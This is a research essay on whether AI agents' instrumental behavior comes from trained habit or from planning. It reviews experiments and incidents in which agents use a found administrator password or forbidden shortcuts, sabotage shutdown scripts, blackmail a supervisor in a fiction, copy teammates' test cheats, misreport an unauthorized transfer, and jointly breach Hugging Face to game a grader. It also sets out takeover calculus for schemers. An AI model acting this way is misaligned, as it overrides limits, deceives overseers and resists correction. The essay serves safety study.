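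A hypothetical agent has to move 5,000 customer records to a new system. Training rewarded it for finishing tasks, and it now has a drive to finish them. After 4,000 records, it finds that the rest need approval from a manager who is away until Monday. It writes out its options, which are to wait, look for someone else to approve the transfer, or use an administrator's password it noticed in an old settings file. It predicts that only the password will let it finish today, tries it on one record, checks the result and starts on the others.

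To test for new opportunities, we could give the agent an unfamiliar transfer tool with a page of instructions, and also tell it that the new system will automatically import any missing records on Sunday. To test for lag, we could disable the password in one run and cancel the whole project in another, checking each time that the agent has understood. For the off-distribution test, we could give it a job with no natural end, such as monitoring a system in which nothing goes wrong.

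| Test | How it gets past obstacles | Whether it keeps trying to finish |
|---|---|---|
| New opportunity | Uses the unfamiliar tool correctly at the first attempt | Ignores the automatic import and keeps moving records |
| Lag | Looks for another method as soon as the password fails | Acknowledges that the project is canceled, then moves the remaining records |
| Off-distribution | Learns its way around the unfamiliar system | Invents a list of repairs, completes them and reports that the job is done |

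The middle column is what we would expect of a planner, and the last column is what we would expect of an adaptation-executor. The agent would plan a way around a new kind of lock, though someone who concluded that it was only an executor might expect the lock to stop it. It would also carry on after learning that the work was useless, which might surprise someone who thought it was only a planner. We can predict both results if we say that it plans toward finishing tasks, a proxy that usually went with reward in training.

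An agent that sought reward for its own sake could behave the same way if it believed that graders count finished tasks. Højmark and colleagues' method of giving two copies of a model opposite beliefs about what graders reward could help distinguish reward-seeking from a drive to finish. One copy would believe that graders reward stopping after a cancellation, and the other that they reward carrying on. If only the first copy stopped, finishing would seem to be a means to reward. If both carried on, the drive to finish would be the better explanation.

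A model's behavior also varies from run to run, so each entry in the table should be a rate. An agent that stops after 95% of cancellations would probably pass a single trial, but it would continue about fifty of every thousand canceled projects.

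## What experiments show about instrumental behavior in AI agents

Researchers have tested AI agents in situations much like that of the agent moving customer records, where the permitted way to finish a task fails and a forbidden one is available. Agents usually don't use the forbidden way. When they do, they mostly seem to be trying to finish the task, and only a few results hint that they want to survive.

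### When the permitted route is blocked

The Instrumental Choices benchmark is the most useful of these experiments because it changes one condition at a time. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues built seven tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. In one, a team is about to run out of cloud credits. The agent can scale down services and ask for an extension, or it can use a finance tool to take credits from another team. The prompt doesn't mention the shortcut, so the agent has to find it among the files and tools. In other tasks, the agent can override a maintenance lock, submit a job under someone else's account or leave hidden notes for its future sessions. Agents took a shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%).

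Each task came in eight versions, and ten models attempted each one three times, for a total of 210 runs per version across all tasks. The counts below are calculated from the rates and differences in the paper.

| Version | Runs with a shortcut, out of 210 |
|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, official route open (baseline) | 4 |
| Baseline, but someone is watching | 6 |
| Baseline, but the rules are vague | 14 |
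| Baseline, but success is critical | 4 |
| Success is critical, with existential language added | 3 |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 17 |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 |
| Shortcut forbidden, official route blocked | 37 |

The two versions with a permitted shortcut give the clearest evidence of planning. They differ only in whether the shortcut helps, and making it useless lowered the rate of shortcut use by 7.6 percentage points, almost to zero. An agent that used any tool it was allowed to use would have taken the shortcut about equally often in both versions. These agents also didn't need repeated failures to learn that the shortcut was useless. In this respect they resemble the rats that stopped pressing a lever for food they no longer wanted.

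Blocking the official route had the largest effect, as we would expect if agents break rules when they gain from it. An audit of the 86 cases, done largely by other AI models, confirmed that 83 were shortcuts that served the task. In 74 of those 83, the agent had tried the official route first, and in 69 it had opened a document that set out the rules.

Raising the stakes made no difference, but this is only weak evidence against maximizing. An agent that weighs the value of success against the downside of breaking a rule should break it more often as success becomes more valuable. But the stakes rose only in versions where the official route was open, and across all such versions that route succeeded in 95.7% of valid runs, so a shortcut could add at most about 4.3 percentage points to the chance of success. If an agent counted breaking the rule as a loss equal to 20% of the value of an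 ordinary success, success would have to become nearly five times as valuable before the shortcut was worth taking. Raising the stakes with the official route blocked would be a much stronger test, and none of the eight versions does that.

Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 cases, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 took no shortcuts. Even when the official route was blocked, agents did not take the shortcut in 173 of 210 runs. An agent that avoided the shortcut could still have been planning. In two runs of the cloud-credit task, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.1 each did what the rules allowed and were still 500 credits short. GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and explained that a transfer needed approval from Finance. GLM-5.1 made the transfer and wrote that Finance would reconcile it later. Both had evidently worked out what the transfer would do, but GPT-5.5 gave the rule more weight.

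The researchers then tested the two Gemini models again on the three tasks with the most shortcuts. With the official route blocked, the models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. A reminder to report obstacles cut this to 4 of 18. Offering an approved form for reporting obstacles, which counted as completing the task, also cut it to 4 of 18. If the models had taken shortcuts only because they lacked an accepted way to finish, the form should have worked better than the reminder, which mostly left them with an unfinished task. One model used the form, but only after overriding the maintenance lock and finishing the job.

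Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no evidence of coherent strategic planning against users. Some final reports were false, such as one that called an unauthorized transfer "finance-approved", but the researchers declined to infer deliberate deception. The tasks were also short, so an agent with a long-term plan would have had few chances to reveal it.

### One model at sixteen points in training

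In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) tested sixteen versions of the open model OLMo-3-7B-Think, saved at different stages of its training and released by its developers. Comparing these versions can show when in training a behavior arose, which testing only the finished model can't. The test was InstrumentalEval, a set of 76 written scenarios from *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (He et al., 2025) that cover evading shutdown, hacking, self-copying, hiding unwanted behavior, pretending to be aligned, and deception. The model only writes what it would do, and a second model judges whether the answer shows instrumental behavior.

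| Stage of training | Instrumental answers | Agreement between two judges |
|---|---|---|
| After supervised training on example answers | 25.0% | 75% |
| After training on pairs of better and worse answers | 38.2% | 64% |
| Early in reinforcement learning (step 200) | 46.1% | 55% |
| Later in reinforcement learning (step 800) | 22.4% | 78% |
| Final version | 11.8% | 88% |

He et al. expected reinforcement learning to make models more prone to instrumental goals, and compared finished models trained in different ways. Those models also differ in many other respects, so following one model through its training is a better test. In OLMo-3, the rate of instrumental behavior rose at first, but more than half of the increase came before reinforcement learning began, and by the end the rate was lower than at the start. A larger model in the same family also ended lower, falling from 35.5% after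 supervised training to 22.4%.

The peak is the least certain part of this result. With only 76 scenarios, each answer moves the rate by 1.3 points, and the 95% interval at step 200 runs from 34% to 58%. The two judges agreed on only 55% of answers at that step, compared with the roughly 50% expected if both had guessed at random. The fall at the end is better supported, but it could be partly an artifact of the study's limit on answer length. The study cut off answers at 1,024 tokens, or roughly 750 words, and reasoning models often write more than that before reaching a conclusion. If the later versions reasoned at greater length, more of their answers would have stopped before proposing anything, and the judges would easily agree that such answers were harmless.

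If the fall is real, selection offers a simple explanation. This reinforcement learning rewarded correct answers to problems that a program could check, such as mathematics and coding exercises. Avoiding shutdown doesn't help solve these problems, so it earned no extra reward. The result is therefore weak evidence about training on long tasks with tools, where extra computing time or someone else's password might raise the score.

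Scores on InstrumentalEval also depend strongly on instructions. Hoscilowicz (2026), in *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, added a short passage to the end of each scenario. When the passage encouraged a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to keep itself running and hold on to resources, 82% of its answers were instrumental, compared with 3% when the passage required openness and obedience to human overrides. A score on this benchmark therefore mostly measures what a model does under particular instructions, and is weak evidence of any goal the model brings to every situation.

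### Survival or an unfinished task?

In 2025 Palisade Research, a nonprofit that investigates dangerous AI behavior, gave agents a chance to avoid shutdown. Each agent solved a series of math problems, running a command to get the next one. Partway through, the agent received a message that the next request would trigger a script to shut the machine down. It could allow the shutdown or sabotage the script and carry on. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) reports that the three most capable of the thirteen models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

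The agents could have been resisting shutdown to survive or to finish the problems. Their original instructions didn't make clear whether finishing the problems or allowing shutdown took priority. When Palisade told them to allow shutdown, the resistance rate fell to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when Palisade told it that shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

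Researchers at Google DeepMind reran a version of Palisade's experiment with Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini. They told the models that allowing shutdown took priority, and that the way to allow it was to keep asking for the next problem. All resistance disappeared, even when they added that the model would be wiped and replaced by a newer one, a threat that should have triggered any drive to survive. They also tried the original instructions with the shutdown moved to after the agent had handed in its answers, and all three models complied every time. A model that valued its own survival would have had just as much reason to resist then, so the resistance Palisade saw probably came from trying to finish the problems.

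A participant in a one-week project for BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, got a similar result with o4-mini. The model resisted in about 15 of 100 runs under Palisade's instructions and in none under DeepMind's. A hundred runs are too few to rule out rare resistance, since a model that resisted 3% of the time would have about a 5% chance of never resisting in 100 runs.

Critics replied that resisting shutdown in order to finish a task is instrumental convergence. Omohundro's chess robot does the same thing, and almost any other task would give an agent the same reason to resist. They are right about the logic, but the source of the goal also matters. If the goal comes from the user's instructions, the user can add a limit to it, as the DeepMind researchers did, but the same instruction may not work if training has given the model a goal of its own. Thorstad adds that the experiment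 covered only one task, in which resisting shutdown did no serious harm, and that most of the persistent resistance came from a single model.

Other experiments are harder to explain by an unfinished task. In one that Thorstad describes, Claude 4 read fictional emails showing that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. Claude then threatened to reveal the affair. When the Anthropic researchers removed the assigned goal and made clear that the replacement would have the same goals, most of the models they tested still resorted to blackmail. The researchers suspected a mixture of self-preservation, bad reasoning about the company's interests and doubts about the setup. The models may also have been continuing the story as a thriller would, because the plot resembles one.

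Some researchers have tried to separate self-preservation from task completion as motives. *Survive at All Costs* (2026) added different kinds of pressure to its test cases. Qwen3-8B, a small model, made risky choices 8% of the time with no added pressure. This rose to 15% when the prompt stressed the model's own value, 18% when it stressed long-term interests and 46% when it stressed the mission. The passage about the mission also warned the model that it would "become nothing" after shutdown, so the 46% figure isn't clear evidence that task completion was the motive. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) looks instead for logical inconsistencies in a model's decisions. This seems promising, because an unfinished task wouldn't explain why a model applied a different standard to its own replacement than to the replacement of others.

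The most recent tests use more ordinary work. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted shutdown requests into recordings of agents doing programming jobs and asked seven models to continue from there. The models could check a signature to verify that a request was genuine. Across 63,000 trials, they failed to comply with 0.8% to 3.6% of requests, depending on the set of jobs. The highest rate for any one model on a single set was 11.7%, for Qwen 3.8 27B. Without the signature check, that model's rate on the same set was 47.5%, and Claude Fable 5's rate rose from 0% to 23%. Some of what looks like resistance may therefore be reasonable suspicion of unsigned messages.

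One of the six requests, which works much like the lag test, was a notice that the team had canceled the task and would not use the agent's changes. It was the only request that didn't order the agent to stop, yet models resisted it least on all three sets of jobs when the signature check was available. On recordings of real developers' work, they ignored it 0.3% of the time, compared with 2.7% for a plain order to stop. An agent with a strong drive to finish, like the one that went on moving records after the project was canceled, would have kept working, but these models mostly stopped when the work became pointless.

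The reasons models gave for carrying on also mostly concerned the task or doubts about the request. Some wrote that the task came first or that they were nearly finished. Kimi K3 treated a warning that it had used 95% of its token budget, the amount of text allowed for the job, as a reason to apply its fix before the budget ran out. But many responses included no reason, and a stated reason may not be the real one. Biyani and colleagues also tested only goals that came from the instructions. An agent that talked its operator out of ever requesting a shutdown would have scored as fully compliant.

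### Copying a teammate's cheat

AI agents increasingly work in teams, where they can learn from one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents and found that cheating spreads easily. Each agent had a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct solution would fail. The instructions forbade code written just to get past a test and told agents to report a problem they couldn't solve as specified. Only 7% of agents cheated when working alone. In teams, agents could open a file showing what their teammates had submitted in the previous round. Among those who saw a cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. About 80% of the agents ran on one model, gpt-5.6-luna.

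The cheating looks more like copying than calculation. An agent working alone could run the tests, see that correct code failed and work out how to get past the faulty test. If agents cheated whenever it helped them, many more would have done so without an example.

Stronger evidence comes from experiments in which the cheat lost its value. In one, agents saw an accepted cheat followed by a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalized the cheater. This should deter an agent that cheats for the reward, just as learning that food is poisoned should deter someone from eating it. The share of agents that cheated fell from 96% to 68%, so most still cheated. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, and 34% of the agents that then saw those cheats cheated anyway.

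Simple copying doesn't explain some of Vaid's other results. When single agents were told only that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated, with no example to follow. They may have calculated that cheating would work, or taken the statement as a hint that cheating was allowed. Vaid favors the second explanation, that agents treat acceptance as permission. In support of this, adding a note that the test was known to be faulty cut cheating by GPT-4.1 from 86% to 44%, even though the cheat would still have passed.

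A teammate's cheat also demonstrates a method, which could explain why a rejected cheat still spread. An agent that tried it could see that the code passed. In the first experiment, every agent that cheated wrote its own code, so these agents had understood the trick well enough to adapt it. But agents also cheated more often when the trick came from someone else. All 84 did so after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, compared with 72 of 84 when the identical code appeared as their own earlier attempt.

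The effect seems to last only as long as the conversation. After seeing an accepted cheat, 70% of agents cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those who had seen no cheat. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the difference mostly disappeared (39% against 32%). Not every model copies the cheating. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat 84 times and reported the faulty test every time.

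As with the paper mills and their tax credit, the first to find a trick gives us better evidence of planning than those who follow. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes an agent trying to prove theorems that discovered it could redefine symbols to make an unproved conjecture trivially true, and saved the discovery for later use. Other agents then found the false proofs in a shared library while looking for good techniques. They didn't have to work out anything new about the grader, as the first agent had.

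Incidents like this can make cheating look more contagious than it is. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that, in one case, agents probably would not have found a message board where other agents had posted exploits unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. Vaid's 94% figure could have the same problem, because it comes from an experiment in which agents saw cheats by their actual teammates. Most of the other experiments, including the one in which 96% cheated, avoid this problem because the experimenter planted the first cheat.

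### A trained habit or a plan learned from people

None of these experiments can distinguish a habit strengthened by reinforcement learning from a plan learned from human text. When GLM-5.1 took the other team's credits, it may have been following a habit of trying another method whenever the first one fails, which probably earns reward on many programming tasks. It may also have been copying people, since its training text must contain many accounts of employees who get around a rule to meet a deadline and settle it with Finance afterward. Or it may have predicted the results of each option and chosen the transfer because it would work.

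The contrast between useful and useless shortcuts is evidence against a crude habit of using every available tool. It doesn't show whether a model is imitating people or working out the consequences for itself. People in stories and office emails don't usually take useless shortcuts either, so a model that imitated them closely enough would show the same contrast.

Some evidence suggests that human text alone can produce this kind of behavior. Hoscilowicz also tested Qwen3 models that had been pretrained but not yet trained to follow instructions. The 30-billion-parameter version gave instrumental answers in 25% of scenarios even when the added passage forbade them. Such models are bad at following instructions, so the passage may have had no effect, but reinforcement learning can't have been the source of the answers. Fortune (2026) reports on a University of California study in which models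 acted to protect other models from shutdown. One explanation is that they had learned the human instinct to protect others. Saving another model wouldn't obviously help with most tasks, so the behavior looks more copied from humans than planned.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies of systems available up to mid-2025 and rated the evidence for self-preservation as only "weakly plausible". The rating means that the evidence has serious gaps, not that the risk is low. There were more studies of strategic deception, but the reviewers could not tell whether models were pursuing a goal or matching patterns in an artificial prompt.

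A small navigation experiment comes close to the test psychologists use on rats. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the model GPT-OSS-20B find its way across a grid. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key. When there was no door, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs. When two equally short paths led to the goal and one had a useless key on it, the model picked up the key 67% of the time, compared with the roughly 50% expected if keys had no effect on its choice. Unlike the key-collecting agent in Langosco and colleagues' game, this model was not trained to open chests. It may have learned from stories and games that keys are valuable, or inferred that this key mattered because the prompt explained what keys do.

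To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to control what the model has learned from experience. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) suggests that a machine version of the rat experiment should start with an agent trained by the consequences of its actions. Researchers could invent a workaround that appears nowhere in human text, train one copy of a model on tasks where the workaround earns reward, and have a second copy only read a description of it. They would then tell both copies that the workaround no longer does anything and see whether either still used it at the first opportunity. If only the first copy did, reinforcement learning would have produced a habit. If neither did, the trained copy would have passed the same test as the rats that stopped pressing the lever.

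Researchers could run a cheaper experiment by testing existing checkpoints of OLMo-3 on the two versions of Instrumental Choices in which the shortcut is permitted, assuming such small models can operate the tools. If the checkpoint from before reinforcement learning already ignored the useless shortcut and took the useful one, it must have learned the difference from text and examples, before any grader rewarded it for finishing a task.

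## Whether selected instrumental behavior would be safer than planned

An AI system that gathers resources out of trained habit sounds less alarming than one that has worked out what resources are good for. The argument that it really would be less dangerous goes like this:

1. Selected habits work only in conditions like those that produced them.
2. The gravest things an AI system could do, such as seizing control from people, would take place in conditions it has never met.
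3. A system with nothing but habits would therefore fail at them, while a planner might succeed.

*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026), a short follow-up to Mallen and Shlegeris's essay, makes the central claim most clearly. It argues that a kludge that fits its training tasks is unlikely to be competent at "highly unprecedented strategies". A reward-seeker, by contrast, would have a reason to try any new route to reward it could think of.

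The philosopher Joe Carlsmith supports the argument by listing what an AI system needs before it will seek power in the way people usually fear. A kludge could lack most of these things. The system must be able to plan, and its plans must control what it does. A language model, for example, can write a decent business plan without choosing its words by predicting their effects. The system must also stick to a plan long enough to carry it out, know enough about the world to see that power would help, and care about results far enough ahead for power to be useful. An agent with ten minutes to finish a coding task might benefit from extra computing power but have no time to get it.

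### Habits in new conditions

Some habits work well far from where they arose. The CoinRun agent still jumped and dodged skillfully after the coin moved. Rats that reach a remote island by ship have no plan for living there and no ancestors who did, but their habit of eating whatever they can catch works very well on birds that never evolved a fear of them.

Seizing control would probably take many unfamiliar steps, though, and a habit would have to suit each one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 20 steps and that a system's habits happen to be right for each with probability 0.7. It gets through all of them with probability

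0.7²⁰ ≈ 0.0008,

or less than one in a thousand. A planner that gets each step right 98% of the time succeeds in 67% of cases. Now let the system with habits try each step up to three times, with the same chance each time. It then gets past a step with probability 1 − 0.3³ = 0.973, and past all 20 with probability 0.58.

So the first premise depends on whether the system can survive its mistakes. Trying something else after a failure can itself be a trained habit. The premise is fairly convincing for attempts to seize control, because a failed attempt would usually alert people who could stop the next one. It is much less convincing for slow gains in money, access or influence, where a refused request has almost no consequences for the system.

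### Harm in ordinary conditions

The second premise may be true of a sudden takeover, but serious harm doesn't require one. The paper mills that collected about $9 billion in tax credits didn't need a joint plan, and many only had to copy what had worked for a rival. Similarly, ten thousand AI agents might each request slightly more access than their tasks require. Each request could be reasonable to grant, but together they could leave people dependent on systems they can't easily restrict.

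Carlsmith calls the more extreme version uncoordinated power-seeking, in which many AI systems go wrong separately. He points out that anyone who predicts this has to explain why the systems would all go wrong at about the same time, since a long gap would let people correct one failure before the next. Part of the explanation is that copies of a single model share the same habits. The Cooperative AI Foundation adds that copies often share surroundings too, such as a company's code or a popular website. One feature of those surroundings could set off the same bad behavior in every copy, even if none of them pursues a goal from one context to the next. The foundation still considers such failures less risky than a group of schemers working together.

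Poor work could do great damage in entirely familiar conditions. In a 2026 essay for Redwood Research, Mallen calls it "Potemkin work". AI companies increasingly use models to develop new models. Research that makes models more capable is fairly easy to check with test scores, but research on whether models are safe is harder to check. A model that does well only where someone might look will therefore speed up capabilities research more than safety research, and its reports may convince developers that they have solved problems they haven't.

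Mallen is writing about fitness-seekers, but a kludge that habitually polishes whatever graders look at would have much the same effect. He also concedes that models may do poor work on such problems because training gave them little feedback on them. If safety depends mostly on people having enough time to do the research themselves, sloppy AI work might help by slowing everything down.

### Habits that come with planning

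Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that an advanced AI guided by a kludge of competing heuristics, or rules of thumb, could be dangerous even if it couldn't plan. They think such a system would probably be able to plan as well, because planning is so widely useful. But training keeps useful heuristics, so even without planning the system may do useful things in general, and these could include seeking power, which is useful for most goals. They suggest that many people would take control of humanity if they could do so securely, and that in some cases this could come from learned heuristics about the benefits of having power over others.

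A system need not reason perfectly to be dangerous, so the argument that heuristics could be enough is right on that point. But training can only fit heuristics to what is useful in the situations it includes. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also cite a mathematical result that seeking power is optimal for most reward functions, but the result concerns ideal choices, which a system relying on heuristics would have the most trouble making in a new situation. The human example is doubtful as well, since a person who took control of humanity would surely have to plan it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung accept that systems bound by heuristics may pose a lower risk of takeover, though nobody has confirmed this in complex environments.

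Their point that such systems would also plan is more important, because the leading models already do. A system can plan ways to satisfy a trained drive, as the Efe did when they walked for hours to get tobacco. Premise 1 then offers little protection, because the planning works in new conditions even if the drive is narrow and out of date.

A recent incident may be an example. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026). Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined about 1,300 records of what the agents did and wrote. OpenAI had given the agents a cybersecurity test with many impossible tasks. The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn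 how the automatic grader worked, so they could get a passing score anyway.

Training strengthens narrow aims such as getting a passing score, but the agents pursued this one for days, running experiments and dividing the labor. Some of this wasn't new. OpenAI says agents had been using unauthorized message boards in training since May. It seems unlikely that training had ever rewarded an attack on another company, although the investigation didn't cover how the behavior arose. If it never had, the agents went well beyond anything that had worked before in pursuit of a modest aim.

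Carlsmith thinks there is a real possibility that an AI system would first seek power as a means, be reinforced for doing so, and come to value power for its own sake. He sets this case aside because the usual arguments about AI risk don't rely on it. But such a system would combine the dangers of planned and selected behavior, since it would plan to get power and wouldn't stop when power had no further use.

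### Kludges, fitness-seekers and schemers

The table compares typical cases. Real models are likely to be mixtures.

| | Kludge | Fitness-seeker | Schemer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach in new situations | Patchy, depending on which motivations the situation sets off | Wide, while reward or selection still has a clear meaning | Wide |
| Ease of noticing | Easy in common situations, hard in rare ones | Usually easy at first, but hard if it seeks deployment | Hard |
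| Persistence under retraining | Developers can remove each habit they find | Behavior changes quickly, but the aim may remain | High, because it can comply on purpose |
| Coordination between copies | Copies may fail alike without cooperating | Weak if each copy wants only its own reward | Strong if copies share a goal |

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* allows that some kludges would try to take over the world if they got the chance, while others would behave in deployment much as they did in training. Narrow kludges are more reassuring. For example, Anthropic researchers produced a model that cheated for reward in coding tasks but behaved well in ordinary conversation. An earlier Redwood Research essay suggests that rote habits of cheating are probably less dangerous than fitness-seeking because they involve less ambition and depend more on familiar circumstances.

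Retraining affects the three kinds differently. Penalizing one of a kludge's bad habits should weaken that habit and leave the others unchanged. A fitness-seeker only needs to learn that the grading has changed, so a few examples may change its behavior across many tasks. This makes it look easy to correct, even though it still has the same goal.

The Hugging Face incident is most relevant to coordination. Redwood Research expects reward-seeking copies to be selfish, so one would readily report another if that earned it reward. Wijk and colleagues instead found a great deal of cooperation. OpenAI intended the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. Of the 533 agents active on the message board while the attack was growing, over 90% quickly took part. Some agreed to experiments that might ruin their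 chance of passing but would give the group useful information.

This is evidence against relying on selfishness to stop copies from cooperating, though it doesn't prove that reward-seekers are unselfish. Agents recruiting others for the risky experiments often looked for ones with little budget left, which had little to lose. Many agents also reasoned that the group's research would be broadly useful, possibly to themselves as well. And OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases. A drive for a passing score and a trained habit of helping other agents would explain the result quite well. In that case, the cooperation came from the habit, and selfish planners without it might not have cooperated.

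### Why fitness-seekers are safer than schemers but still dangerous

Mallen considers fitness-seekers notably safer than schemers because they are less ambitious, more selfish and easier to notice. A version of Carlsmith's framework for an AI's incentives shows why ambition matters. Suppose a system values successful takeover at *S*, a failed attempt at *F* and continued good behavior at *N*, and that an attempt would succeed with probability *p*. If it has no objection to the methods, it should try when

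*p* × *S* + (1 − *p*) × *F* > *N*.

Suppose *S* is 100 and *F* is 0. A schemer that wants to fill the world with paperclips gets little from good behavior, so its *N* might be 20, and it should try once its chance of success passes 20%. People can easily give a reward-seeker nearly everything it wants, so its *N* might be 99, and it should try only if its chance of success is above 99%.

But the fitness-seeker also depends on people to keep providing the reward. If it assigns a one in five chance to their stopping, and values that outcome at 0, *N* falls to about 79. As the system becomes more capable, *p* rises too, and taking control could become the most reliable way to secure even a modest reward. This is why Mallen warns in the Redwood Research essay that vastly superhuman fitness-seekers would pose an enormous risk. A system acting from habit doesn't estimate *p*, so it might try to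 take control when it has almost no chance of success. The failure would serve as a warning, which is one of the better reasons to think habits safer.

Fitness-seekers could cause harm well before they reached that point. Because they are easy to satisfy, they are also easy to bribe, so a person or another AI system could promise them reward for helping it take power from the developers. Their aims may also change during use. A reward-seeker that finds strong evidence that nobody is giving rewards any more might reconsider what it wants, with unpredictable results. If even one copy acquired a long-term goal, it would have a reason to recruit others through shared notes or memory, while a copy that cared only about its present reward would have no reason to spread that attitude. So far there is little evidence of this. The Cooperative AI Foundation observes that the agents in the Hugging Face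 incident kept to the unambitious goal of doing well on their test.

### What selection leaves behind

According to Redwood Research, a developer that notices fitness-seeking must choose between deploying a model with visible faults, training harder against the signs of trouble, and falling behind competitors. Training against the signs may produce a model with better aims. It may also produce a schemer or a model that seeks deployment, since passing inspection serves the aims of both. Mallen therefore expects repeated correction to move models toward faults that are harder to find and remove.

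This worry weakens the argument that a schemer's reasoning about selection would disappear through disuse. When developers look for bad motives and reject the models that show them, a schemer can use that reasoning to decide when to hide its own motives. The same efforts that remove careless fitness-seekers could therefore preserve schemers.

How much selection for hidden bad habits matters depends on the model developers start with. If it has only a few bad habits and does not pursue selection as a goal, correcting the visible ones should leave fewer. Nobody knows how common hidden bad habits are, and selection in their favor has been predicted but not observed.

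Habits and plans also leave different evidence. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the UK's AI Security Institute found that all five frontier models it tested tried to cheat on its cybersecurity tests, at rates of 8% to 14%. A habit that appears 8% of the time will appear at least once in 50 independent tests with probability

1 − 0.92⁵⁰ ≈ 98%.

A planner that recognizes the tests could behave well in all 50 and in the next thousand, but its written reasoning might reveal its plan. Wijk and colleagues could reconstruct the agents' motives largely because the agents had written so much about them. A habit may leave no such record, and a planner may also plan inside the network without writing anything down.

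Rare habits are hard to catch in testing. A habit that appears once in 100,000 tasks has a 1% chance of appearing in 1,000 tests, but in a model that does a million tasks a day it would appear about ten times daily. Developers would then probably discover it from its effects. Those effects could be bad, but they would occur in whichever tasks happened to trigger the habit, whereas a scheming model could wait for the task where acting would benefit it most. Habits are therefore safer than scheming when it comes to detection, provided that a single failure isn't catastrophic.

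### What would change the verdict

Habits without planning would probably be less likely than planning to lead to a sudden seizure of power, but they aren't clearly safer when the harm is slower. The case that they are safer would weaken if systems that demonstrably didn't plan could still gain resources through long sequences of unfamiliar steps, or if habits spread easily between domains, for example if a model rewarded for taking extra computing time began to seek extra money and permissions. The case would strengthen if models with well-established habits of this kind repeatedly failed when the rules and tools were new, and if training on more varied tasks didn't merge those habits into something more general.

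The case that fitness-seekers are safer than schemers depends partly on whether their copies stay selfish. A good test would use agents with no training in cooperation, in a task where an agent that helps the group clearly lowers its own score. If the agents helped anyway, one of the main reasons for thinking fitness-seekers safer would no longer hold.

We also need to know how far an agent will go for a score and whether it stops once it has one. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* asks whether a score-seeking AI would resist being turned off if that would prevent it from getting a good result. Resistance would be alarming, but it wouldn't distinguish a fitness-seeker from a schemer. A more informative test would be to let the agent secure its score, make sure it knows nothing more depends on its behavior, and see whether it gives up the access it gained along the way. A schemer,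 or a system with a drive for power, would have a reason to keep that access, but an agent that wanted only the score would not.
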